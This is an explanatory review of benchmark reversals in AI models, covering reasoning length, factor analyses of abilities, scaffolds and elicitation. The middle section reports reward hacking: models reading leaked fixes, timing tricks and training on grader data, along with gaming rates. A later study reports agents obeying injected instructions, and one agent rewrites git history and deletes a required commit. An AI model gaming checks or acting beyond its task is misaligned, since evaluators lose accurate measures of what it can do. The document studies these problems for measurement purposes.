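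Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was Python code, accuracy fell to about 80%. In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the probability version. On another version, which imitated famous paradoxes, it did better when more distractors made the paradox harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues suggest that o3 had associated the familiar wording with a difficult problem.

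In one set of tests, the researchers asked for more or less reasoning. In the other, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers asked for more reasoning. A model may reason for longer when it is already having trouble with a question, so the ranked answers cannot show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Claude Opus 4's fall in accuracy is better evidence because it appeared in both sets of tests.

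Most of the contest tasks that larger models did worse on barely became harder with longer reasoning. The effect of longer reasoning also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers trained it with rewards for the quality of its reasoning, longer reasoning raised its accuracy, up to a peak of about 77%.

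Long answers may also explain some reversals between models of different sizes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) on which small models beat large ones, by 66.1% to 41.5% on average. The gap's size is partly a product of selection, because the researchers chose these problems for the small models' better results. The reversal named in the title, which comes from limiting the length of answers, is more informative because the same models are compared with and without the limit.

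### Reasoning effort in agents

The evidence that more reasoning does harm is weaker for agents. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared low and high reasoning settings for four models and found that the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If the setting made no difference, the expected count would be about 18, with a standard deviation of 3, so 21 is well within chance. More reasoning can also help a lot. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), it raised the share of five-task episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version.

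In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared results on individual tasks across effort levels. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each of their eight models failed some tasks at the highest effort that it had passed at the lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it lost eight tasks and gained five, a difference that is far from significant (McNemar's test statistic = 0.31). The researchers ran each task only once per setting, so they also analysed another benchmark with four runs per task. Losses occurred there too, but at rates comparable to chance.

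Some of the lost tasks still suggest how extra effort could hurt. In one, the agent had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit that the grader required. Its lower-effort run kept the commit and passed. Repeated runs of this task would show whether greater effort makes that mistake more likely.

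### Gaming the grader

More effort had a clearer effect on *how* agents solved tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents could find official fixes in the projects' commit histories, Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. They then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The scores on the same 44 tasks were as follows:

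| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| History removed, internet restricted | 59.1% | 59.1% |

The apparent benefit of effort disappeared, although with so few tasks a modest real benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Leaks like these can change the overall ranking of models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared models' scores with open and restricted access at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with open access. With access restricted to close the leaks, it lost by 71.6% to 76.1%. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

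Graders that catch gaming can create the opposite problem, in which the stronger model solves tasks by forbidden means and gets no credit. An evaluator can count such runs as passes, count them as failures or exclude them. The table below compares these rules for three invented agents on one task:

| Agent | Would solve honestly | Gaming passes | Gaming fails | Gaming excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
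| A never games the grader | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B games half its runs at random | 90% | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| C games only the runs it cannot solve | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Counting gamed runs as failures ranks A above B, although B is better at the task. Excluding those runs gives the right result for B but makes C, the weakest of the three, look perfect. Counting them as passes overstates both B and C. The right rule depends on what the agent would have done without the loophole, and only a rerun with the loophole closed can show that directly.

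METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, applied all three rules to GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
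| Passes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Excluding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The treatment of cheating also changes the ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol is behind it if cheating counts as failure and far ahead if it counts as success.

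Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised on the web page *Reward Hacking*, describes two methods of gaming that Anthropic had not seen in earlier models. In a test of how much the model could speed up AI training code, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic checked all transcripts for problems such as cheating and broken tools, excluded the runs it flagged, and had people review every run with a maximum score. An excluded run cannot count as a failure, so it cannot itself cause a reversal. But if the model gamed the grader mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs would overstate its ability.

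### Which falls have lasted

Some of the early declines disappeared within a generation of models. GPT-4 was almost perfect on Modus Tollens, where most earlier model families had dropped to nearly zero. But on Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show a similar mixture. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested 375 cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one on part of a benchmark, this time asking both to reason step by step. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost, but they remained clearly behind in 96 cases. Some recovery would be expected even without the new prompt, because the study selected cases where the larger models had done poorly.

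Newer Claude Opus models have depended more on leaked answers. In Jain's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the leaks lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points at maximum effort, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. There was no such increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which lost 3.8 and 3.4 points respectively at extra-high effort.

Other tests give mixed results on whether stronger models game graders more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites one benchmark on which they generally did, except for Claude models, and another on which they did so less. On coding problems with no honest solution, Claude Mythos Preview gamed the tests in 37.5% of cases, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview had found new ways of gaming elsewhere. With instructions not to game the tests, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

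## Do reversals show that models have several distinct abilities?

A stronger model can fail a sound task because the weaker one is better at what the task requires. Suppose models differ in two abilities, such as writing code and recalling scientific facts. Model A has abilities of 2.0 and 0, and Model B has 0.8 and 0.8, so A is stronger on average (1.0 against 0.8). On a task that requires only the second ability and has a difficulty of 0.5, B's chance of passing is σ(0.8 − 0.5), or 57%, and A's is σ(0 − 0.5), or 38%.

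This item is sound because its response curve rises with the ability it requires. The reversal comes from ranking A and B on a single scale.

Multidimensional item response theory keeps the abilities separate:

P = σ(a·θ − d)

Here θ is a list of abilities, and a is a list of loadings, which set how strongly the item depends on each ability. The product a·θ is the sum of each ability times its loading, and d sets how hard the item is. The item above has loadings of 0 and 1 and a d of 0.5. With one ability, the formula reduces to the 2PL, with d equal to a times b.

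On an item that needs only the first ability, also with d = 0.5, A passes 82% of the time and B 57%. Which model counts as stronger depends on the mix of items the designers choose. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds puts A ahead, 60% to 57%. If more than about 55% of the items need the second ability, B scores higher, and A becomes the "weaker" model that still does better on the first kind.

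Adding the abilities together lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other. That may be wrong for agents, since an agent that cannot find a bug gains little from being good at writing patches. Suppose a task needs both abilities at a level of 0.5. A exceeds the first requirement by 1.5 and misses the second by 0.5, while B exceeds both by 0.3. If the average margin counts, A passes 62% of the time and B 57%. If only the smallest margin counts, A passes 38% and B still passes 57%, so an uneven model can lose to a balanced one despite having a higher average. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a formula with one parameter that adjusts between these two rules.

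### What a second ability predicts

A persistent reversal on one item could come from a second ability, but also from a faulty grader or a distractor that misleads stronger models. If a second ability is the cause, B should also beat A on other items that need it. Among items that exactly one of the two models passes, B's expected share is 69% for those that need the second ability and 23% for those that need the first. If there were only one ability, and the chance of passing each item rose with it, B's expected share could not exceed 50% on either kind.

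Clusters of reversals don't prove that models have distinct abilities, because a scaffold can also cause them. If a scaffold's editing tool crashes on large files, its agents will fail every task that involves editing one, and the statistics will look as if editing large files were a separate ability.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for such clusters in the correlations between scores. If one factor explains everything that two benchmarks share, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72, and a much higher observed correlation means the benchmarks also share something else. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats the process on the variation that remains. Researchers often choose how many factors to keep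 by parallel analysis, which retains only those larger than the factors that random data of the same size would produce.

An exploratory analysis uses only the table of results, while a confirmatory one tests a theory about which items belong together. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) ran both on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It favors three factors based on how models respond over seven based on the benchmark's topics, partly because three are simpler. Other studies treat HarmBench as measuring one thing, so the number of abilities also depends on how finely researchers divide the data.

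### The case for one dominant ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *benchmark correlations* that the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If models' abilities in mathematics and coding were unrelated, the correlation between categories would be near zero.

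Factor analyses of capability benchmarks also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70%, though up to three factors explained more variance than they would in random data. When people take a set of cognitive tests, the first component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance.

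Some of the general factor could reflect progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026) tested this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* with 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance, and it still explained 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time. All ten correlations between the benchmarks also stayed positive. The general factor therefore does not come only from comparing old models with new ones, although differences in size between models of the same age could still contribute to it.

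*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* looked for separate abilities within one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's questions carry eight subject labels, and leaderboards often report a score for each. The labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the three main components of the item responses, barely more than the 3.1% average in simulations with a single ability and the same number of models. The result is informative because the same test detected two subject abilities with a correlation of 0.8 in 79% of simulations, though it detected a correlation of 0.9 only about a third of the time.

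One result in the same study does suggest more than one ability. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between models' accuracies was 0.43, whereas a single ability should have produced about 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the simulated single-ability data sets had a value that low. But if abilities differed by subject enough to produce 0.43, the items should also have clustered by subject, and they did not. Neither pattern the researchers simulated fits both results. A second ability that cuts across subjects might fit both, but tests based on subject labels would miss it.

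### Why a large first factor leaves room for reversals

A first factor that explains 90% of the variance sounds as though it should leave almost no reversals. But that percentage depends on how widely the models in the table differ in general ability. Suppose a model's coding score is its general ability plus a talent for coding, and its science score is its general ability plus a separate talent for science. Both talents have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens as the models become more alike in general ability:

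| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between the two scores | Share of variance in first component | Pairs of models that swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 60% | 44% |

The last column gives the share of pairs in which one model is better at coding and the other at science, assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution. Even when the first component explains 90% of the variance, one pair in five splits this way. The talents are equally large in every row. The third row looks far less like a single ability only because its models have similar general abilities, as frontier models do.

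By the same formula, Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 implies that about 23% of pairs of models swap places between two typical benchmarks. Noise in the scores causes some of these swaps. Epoch AI also warns that the range of models inflates the correlations. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

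Krakauer compares models by period, but acknowledges that four recent models are too few to show that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance.

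The choice of models can also hide an ability completely. The ADeLe Team, developers of an alternative method, points out that an ability which nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, produces no factor because it doesn't make their scores differ. If every agent in a table can use a web browser equally well, browsing will not appear as a dimension until someone adds an agent that can't. An ability that no benchmark tests also cannot appear. The choice of models and benchmarks helps explain why earlier studies of language models disagreed, with one reporting a single factor and another three.

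### What is left after the first factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains in a large collection of benchmark scores after removing general capability. The first component, general capability, explained about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

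The second component describes what a model is better or worse at than its general level predicts, so a negative weight here does not mean that Claude models are bad at mathematics. Because the first component's weights are all positive, the second must include some negative ones to be independent of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks above the much stronger Claude Opus 4 on this second component. The table also had many gaps, and filling them with scores from similar models may have made the pattern look more regular than it is.

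Epoch AI uses the second component to contrast two explanations of the first. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and all the scores rise because customers want all of the abilities. Both worlds produce a large first component, but in the contingent world, a company that concentrates on agentic coding will have models that beat generally stronger ones at it, and more runs will not make those reversals disappear. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

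Krakauer also reports a possible trade-off. After the first component was removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Most of this would appear even without a trade-off, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing what they share makes the remainders sum to about zero, which forces their average correlation close to −1/4. Two pairs stayed strongly positive, which is more interesting. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond, and both need long chains of reasoning. GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, correlated with HumanEval, which tests coding.

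Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more data, with results for over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, in which every item depends on general ability and on one ability specific to its benchmark:

P = σ(a₀g + a₁s − d)

Here g is the general ability, s is the specific one, and a₀ and a₁ are the item's loadings on them. Ranking models by g instead of by their average score gave a similar overall order, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one of the roughly forty models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by g.

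The same analysis suggests how training might cause reversals. Models with a chat template, which suggests they were trained to follow instructions, scored much higher on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of instruction-following. They scored lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training the first ability may harm the second, though the estimate for MuSR was much less stable than the one for IFEval. Some of their more flexible statistical models also fitted well even after they shuffled the items between benchmarks at random. A good fit with many factors is therefore weak evidence that the factors correspond to real abilities.

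Safety benchmarks give the clearest case against a single dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated 134 models' abilities on each of eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Their three factors are:

- Refusal strictness, which raises scores on HarmBench and two similar benchmarks and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing is the wrong answer.
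- Truthfulness, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- Contextual harm, measured by AdvBench and the health benchmark Health-ORSC, which has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard have a correlation of about −0.7. In a randomly chosen pair of models, the one that does better on HarmBench will do worse on OR-Bench-Hard about three times in four, so reversals are unavoidable if these models are ranked by one overall safety score. The evidence for the third factor is weaker, because one version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. Refusal strictness is also more a tendency than a skill, so a statistical dimension is not necessarily an ability.

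People and AI models differ more from each other than AI models do among themselves. A four-ability version of Epoch's capability index, published in September 2026, places groups of people and AI models on the same four scales: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer benchmarks. Most people easily solve the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version did.

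However, only 6% of the possible scores were available. The fit produced a single set of axes only after its builders assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs put the groups of people in different places on the agentic axis. The fourth axis may reflect release dates more than ability, because the benchmarks that define it have no results from models released after mid-2024.

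### Is robustness a separate ability in agents?

Most of this evidence comes from questions and answers. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested whether agents that do well in orderly surroundings also do well in messy ones. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email and payments, and planted up to four hazards in each:

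- One of the user's contacts asks for a change that only the user should decide, such as a different new password.
- Text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated to the task.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task does not involve.
- An app returns an error that does not reveal whether the agent's change went through.

The user's request and the correct result stayed the same throughout. With all four hazards present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The five models that did best without hazards fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, and the bottom five fell from 44.0% to 19.5%. The strongest models therefore lost the most, as Lia and Dipta conclude, but only in percentage points. The top five kept half of their original pass rate, and the bottom five kept slightly less than half.

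The order of the models changed a great deal. These are the pass rates for five of them:

| Model | No hazard | Contact's request | Other app | Unclear error | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 45.6% | 53.2% | 96.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 32.8% | 52.9% | 79.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 24.9% | 61.1% | 76.7% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 66.7% | 65.2% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
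| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.6% | 45.4% | 73.2% | 68.3% | 38.1% |

If hazards only made the tasks harder, models with similar scores without hazards would still have similar scores with them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra scored less than two points apart without hazards and 45 points apart with them. Both passed over 90% of tasks without hazards, so that test may have been too easy to separate them. This doesn't explain the reversal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, because Sol was 13 points ahead without hazards and 9 points behind with all four. Sol and Luna each ran every task four times.

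The range of models also makes a large difference to these results. Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between scores with no hazards and with all four is 0.82, which on its own suggests one ability. Among the eight strongest it is close to zero, and 13 of the 27 pairs that were not tied swapped places. Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and some of those pairs were nearly tied with no hazards. Still, an evaluator choosing between two frontier agents would learn little about one score from the other.

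Robustness does not look like one ability, though. Models with higher scores in the orderly version lost a smaller share of their passes to unclear errors, so handling those errors seems to be part of general competence. But these models lost a larger share to requests from contacts and requests involving other apps. A single robustness score would hide the fact that Claude Fable 5.1 was almost unaffected by the errors but lost about half of its passes to requests from contacts.

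Some weaker models may have done well only because they missed the hazard. Qwen3.5 35B passed 39.8% of tasks without hazards and 34.7% with the contact's request, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable agents read more of the messages that contain hazards, and the contact's request reached Gemini 3.8 Flash in up to 98% of runs. Because an agent can't follow a request it never reads, a fair comparison of how well agents resist such requests should count only the runs in which they read them. In those runs, the 16 models followed the request 46.2% of the time on average.

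The size of each effect also depends on how the researchers built the hazard. Agents lost 3.6% of their passes when the unrelated instructions were in an email and 24.3% when they were in a text message. There is good evidence that following the right person's instructions is partly separate from completing tasks, but much weaker evidence on whether the four hazards measure one, two or four further abilities.

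### Scales fixed in advance

Factor analysis infers abilities from the results, so it can explain almost any reversal by adding a dimension. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, define the abilities in advance. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating what an item demands. Most cover cognitive skills, such as logical reasoning, or areas of knowledge, such as natural science. A few cover other features, such as task length. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

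A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it passes half the items. The researchers calculate the pass rate at each level using only items whose other demands are no higher, so that those demands don't interfere. The resulting profile depends only on that model's results, whereas in factor analysis and IRT, adding or removing other models can change a model's profile.

The profiles can explain results that look inconsistent on a single scale. One small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 61.8% on the easier half of a mathematics olympiad benchmark and 59.1% on GPQA, which requires less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge. Across the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while training to reason at length raised reasoning abilities even in small models. We should therefore expect a large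 model without such training to beat a small reasoning model on items that require a lot of knowledge and lose to it on puzzles, regardless of which has the higher average score.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scales by predicting whether each model would pass individual items. Their accuracy score was how often an item the model passed had a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. Guessing would score 50%. Predictions based on the demand ratings scored 84% on familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

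Good predictions do not prove that there are 18 abilities. Even if models differed in only one, 18 ratings could give a good estimate of how difficult an item is. The stronger evidence for distinct abilities is that models with different training have differently shaped profiles. But the scales are not fully independent, since the learning and abstraction scale has a correlation above 0.8 with two others. A rubric also rates what a correct answer requires, so its ratings cannot show that the answer key is wrong.

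The first version of the scales covers language models answering questions in text, and few of its items are at the highest level. It has no rubric for resisting requests from the wrong person, although the researchers invite others to add scales for such tendencies. With such a rubric, evaluators could rate new agent tasks before any agent attempts them, then check whether Gemini 3.8 Flash does worse than GPT-5.6 Luna mainly on the tasks with high ratings. If this pattern appeared in apps and situations that the hazards study never used, a separate ability would explain it much better than a quirk of one test.

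## Was the stronger model tested at its best?

Poor elicitation (testing conditions that keep a model from performing at its best) may also cause a stronger model to fail a sound task that a weaker one passes. Besides the model and scaffold, an agent's score depends on the token budget (how much text the agent may process before the run ends), the context window (how much text the model can take in at once) and the safeguards that may make the model refuse.

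### Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on AI research tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares three models on six tests of AI research:

| Test | Score | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | best speed-up of low-level code | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Time series | forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| LLM training | average speed-up of training code | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
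| Quadruped | highest score in controlling a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Novel compiler | complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Internal suite 2 | weighted average over research tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

Opus 4.6 is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4.5, but it did worse on the kernel, time series and compiler tests. With an experimental scaffold, it reached a 427× speed-up on the kernel test. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours for a 200× speed-up and 40 hours for 300×. Changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.6 from just below the 8-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 takes this as a sign that the tools were limiting the model.

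Anthropic gives no score for Opus 4.5 with the experimental scaffold, and the older model might have gained just as much from it, so this does not prove that Opus 4.6 is better at writing kernels. The same mismatch in scaffolds would make Opus 4.6 look better than Mythos Preview, whose 399× came from the standard scaffold.

Anthropic reviewed the runs and found failures that a better scaffold might correct. In two kernel subtasks, Opus 4.6 repeatedly used solutions that the instructions ruled out. It also sometimes kept changing a solution that already worked and introduced bugs just before submitting it. A scaffold that saved the best working version would prevent the second problem.

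A bug also initially gave every model a context window of 200,000 tokens, including models that can use a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the table gives the updated scores. At the published precision, only the time series error changed, from 5.86 to 5.80, which is still worse than Opus 4.5's 5.71. New runs would be unlikely to reproduce all five other scores, so Anthropic may have replaced a score only where the rerun improved on it. Either way, the bug does not explain the three reversals.

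Chance may explain some of the cases where a weaker model scored higher. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best run, including on the kernel and time series tests. A best run is a much noisier measure than an average. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the stronger model's average is half a standard deviation higher. After 30 runs each, the weaker model would have the higher average about 3% of the time, but the higher best score about 23% of the time.

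The compiler reversal is also uncertain because the two cards conflict. The Opus 4.6 card describes that model's compiler result as a new best for Claude models, but the later card gives Opus 4.5 a higher score. A chart caption in the Opus 4.6 card also describes the model as substantially better than previous models on the kernel test, but the chart shows many runs, so the caption may refer to typical results.

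### Adding the abilities of the model and the scaffold

Ge and colleagues put their sum of model and scaffold ability into the 1PL formula:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

They fitted this formula to four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which asks agents to make programs faster. The same combination of model and scaffold rarely appears on several leaderboards, but the same model or scaffold often does. These overlaps let them put all four benchmarks on one scale. The average difficulty on that scale is −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO.

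Under this formula, a weaker model with a better scaffold can be more likely to pass a task than a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated ability of 3.33, compared with 2.61 for Claude Opus 4.5. The scaffold estimates are 0.77 for ForgeCode and −0.71 for Claude Code. On a task of difficulty 3, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code has a 41% chance of passing, while Opus 4.5 in ForgeCode has a 59% chance. With the scaffolds swapped, the chances are 75% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for Opus 4.5.

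Claude Code's low value is surprising, since Anthropic develops it for its own models. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.5 did better in at least four other scaffolds than in Claude Code. Many of the other scaffold estimates are weak because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear in the data only once. An unusually good result from one of these could reflect either the scaffold or the one model it was tested with.

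The formula can also predict results for a combination nobody has tested, as long as its model and scaffold each appear elsewhere in the data. Ge and colleagues judged these predictions by the same accuracy score that Zhou and colleagues used for their demand ratings, where guessing gets 50%. The results for unseen combinations were as follows:

| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
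|---|---|---|
| Each task's average pass rate, ignoring the agent | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Standard IRT fitted with the results included | 94.9% | 93.5% |

Ge and colleagues could not run this test on the other two benchmarks, which used one scaffold for every model.

The predictions are good, but they are not strong evidence that the two abilities add. In another test on SWE-bench Verified, the sum scored 93.9%, while using either the larger or the smaller ability alone scored 93.7%. The scores hardly differ, even though these formulas describe very different ways for a scaffold to help. The models range from GPT-3.5, with an ability of −5.0, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3.7, so many comparisons are easy to predict with any reasonable formula.

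*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fitted a similar sum to overall scores on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The sum explained 98.9% of the variance in 20 results from seven models and ten scaffolds. That figure is inflated because the fit estimates 16 numbers from only 20 results, but it is still well above the roughly 79% that the same fit would explain in random data. The estimated effects ranged over 37.6 percentage points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, so the choice of scaffold mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

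A scaffold can change over time while keeping the same name. Three submissions from different dates, all using one scaffold with the same Claude model, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

### When a scaffold helps one model and hinders another

A sum assumes that a better scaffold raises every model's ability by the same amount. It therefore ranks the models in the same order in every scaffold. Here is an invented case that it cannot represent:

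| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% |
| Model B | 55% | 65% |

If all the tasks are equally difficult, the best-fitting sum gives both models a 62.5% chance of passing in Scaffold 1 and 57.5% in Scaffold 2. By this estimate, the models are equal and Scaffold 1 is better for both, although Model B does better in Scaffold 2. Statisticians call it an interaction when a scaffold's effect depends on the model. This can happen, for example, if Scaffold 1 uses an editing format that only Model A learned in training.

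Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much such interactions affect rankings on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They split the variation in results into parts and calculated the reliability of a ranking of models as

V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(ts))

Here t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, V_MT is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, V_MS is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and V_E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks does not reduce the V_MS term, so if V_MS is half as large as V_M, a test with one scaffold cannot have a reliability above 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.89.

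On the nine benchmarks, rankings of model and scaffold combinations had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of models alone had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for choosing a complete agent even when it is a poor guide to which model is stronger. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153.

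The researchers also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models would match under two different scaffolds. Agreement was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852, and lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Scaffolds also affect *which* tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the effect of scaffolds varies more from task to task than the effect of models does. A new scaffold can therefore create reversals on individual tasks even if overall scores stay the same.

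These findings are compatible with the sum's good predictions, because a modest interaction rarely changes the order of models as far apart as those in Ge and colleagues' data, though it can easily change the order of two frontier models. Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

A large difference between scaffolds does not always mean that model and scaffold interact. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores on SWE-bench Verified Mini with two scaffolds. Switching from SWE-Agent to a general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 Medium's from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points and their order stayed the same, so adding a model effect and a scaffold effect describes the scores fairly well.

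The best evidence of interactions between models and scaffolds comes from studies that run every model in every scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, did this with four models and four scaffolds and found that the best scaffold depended on the model and the benchmark. They also recorded how often runs ended normally with something the grader could evaluate, whether or not it was correct. This can help explain reversals, because a strong model may solve a task and still fail if the scaffold crashes before the model submits its answer.

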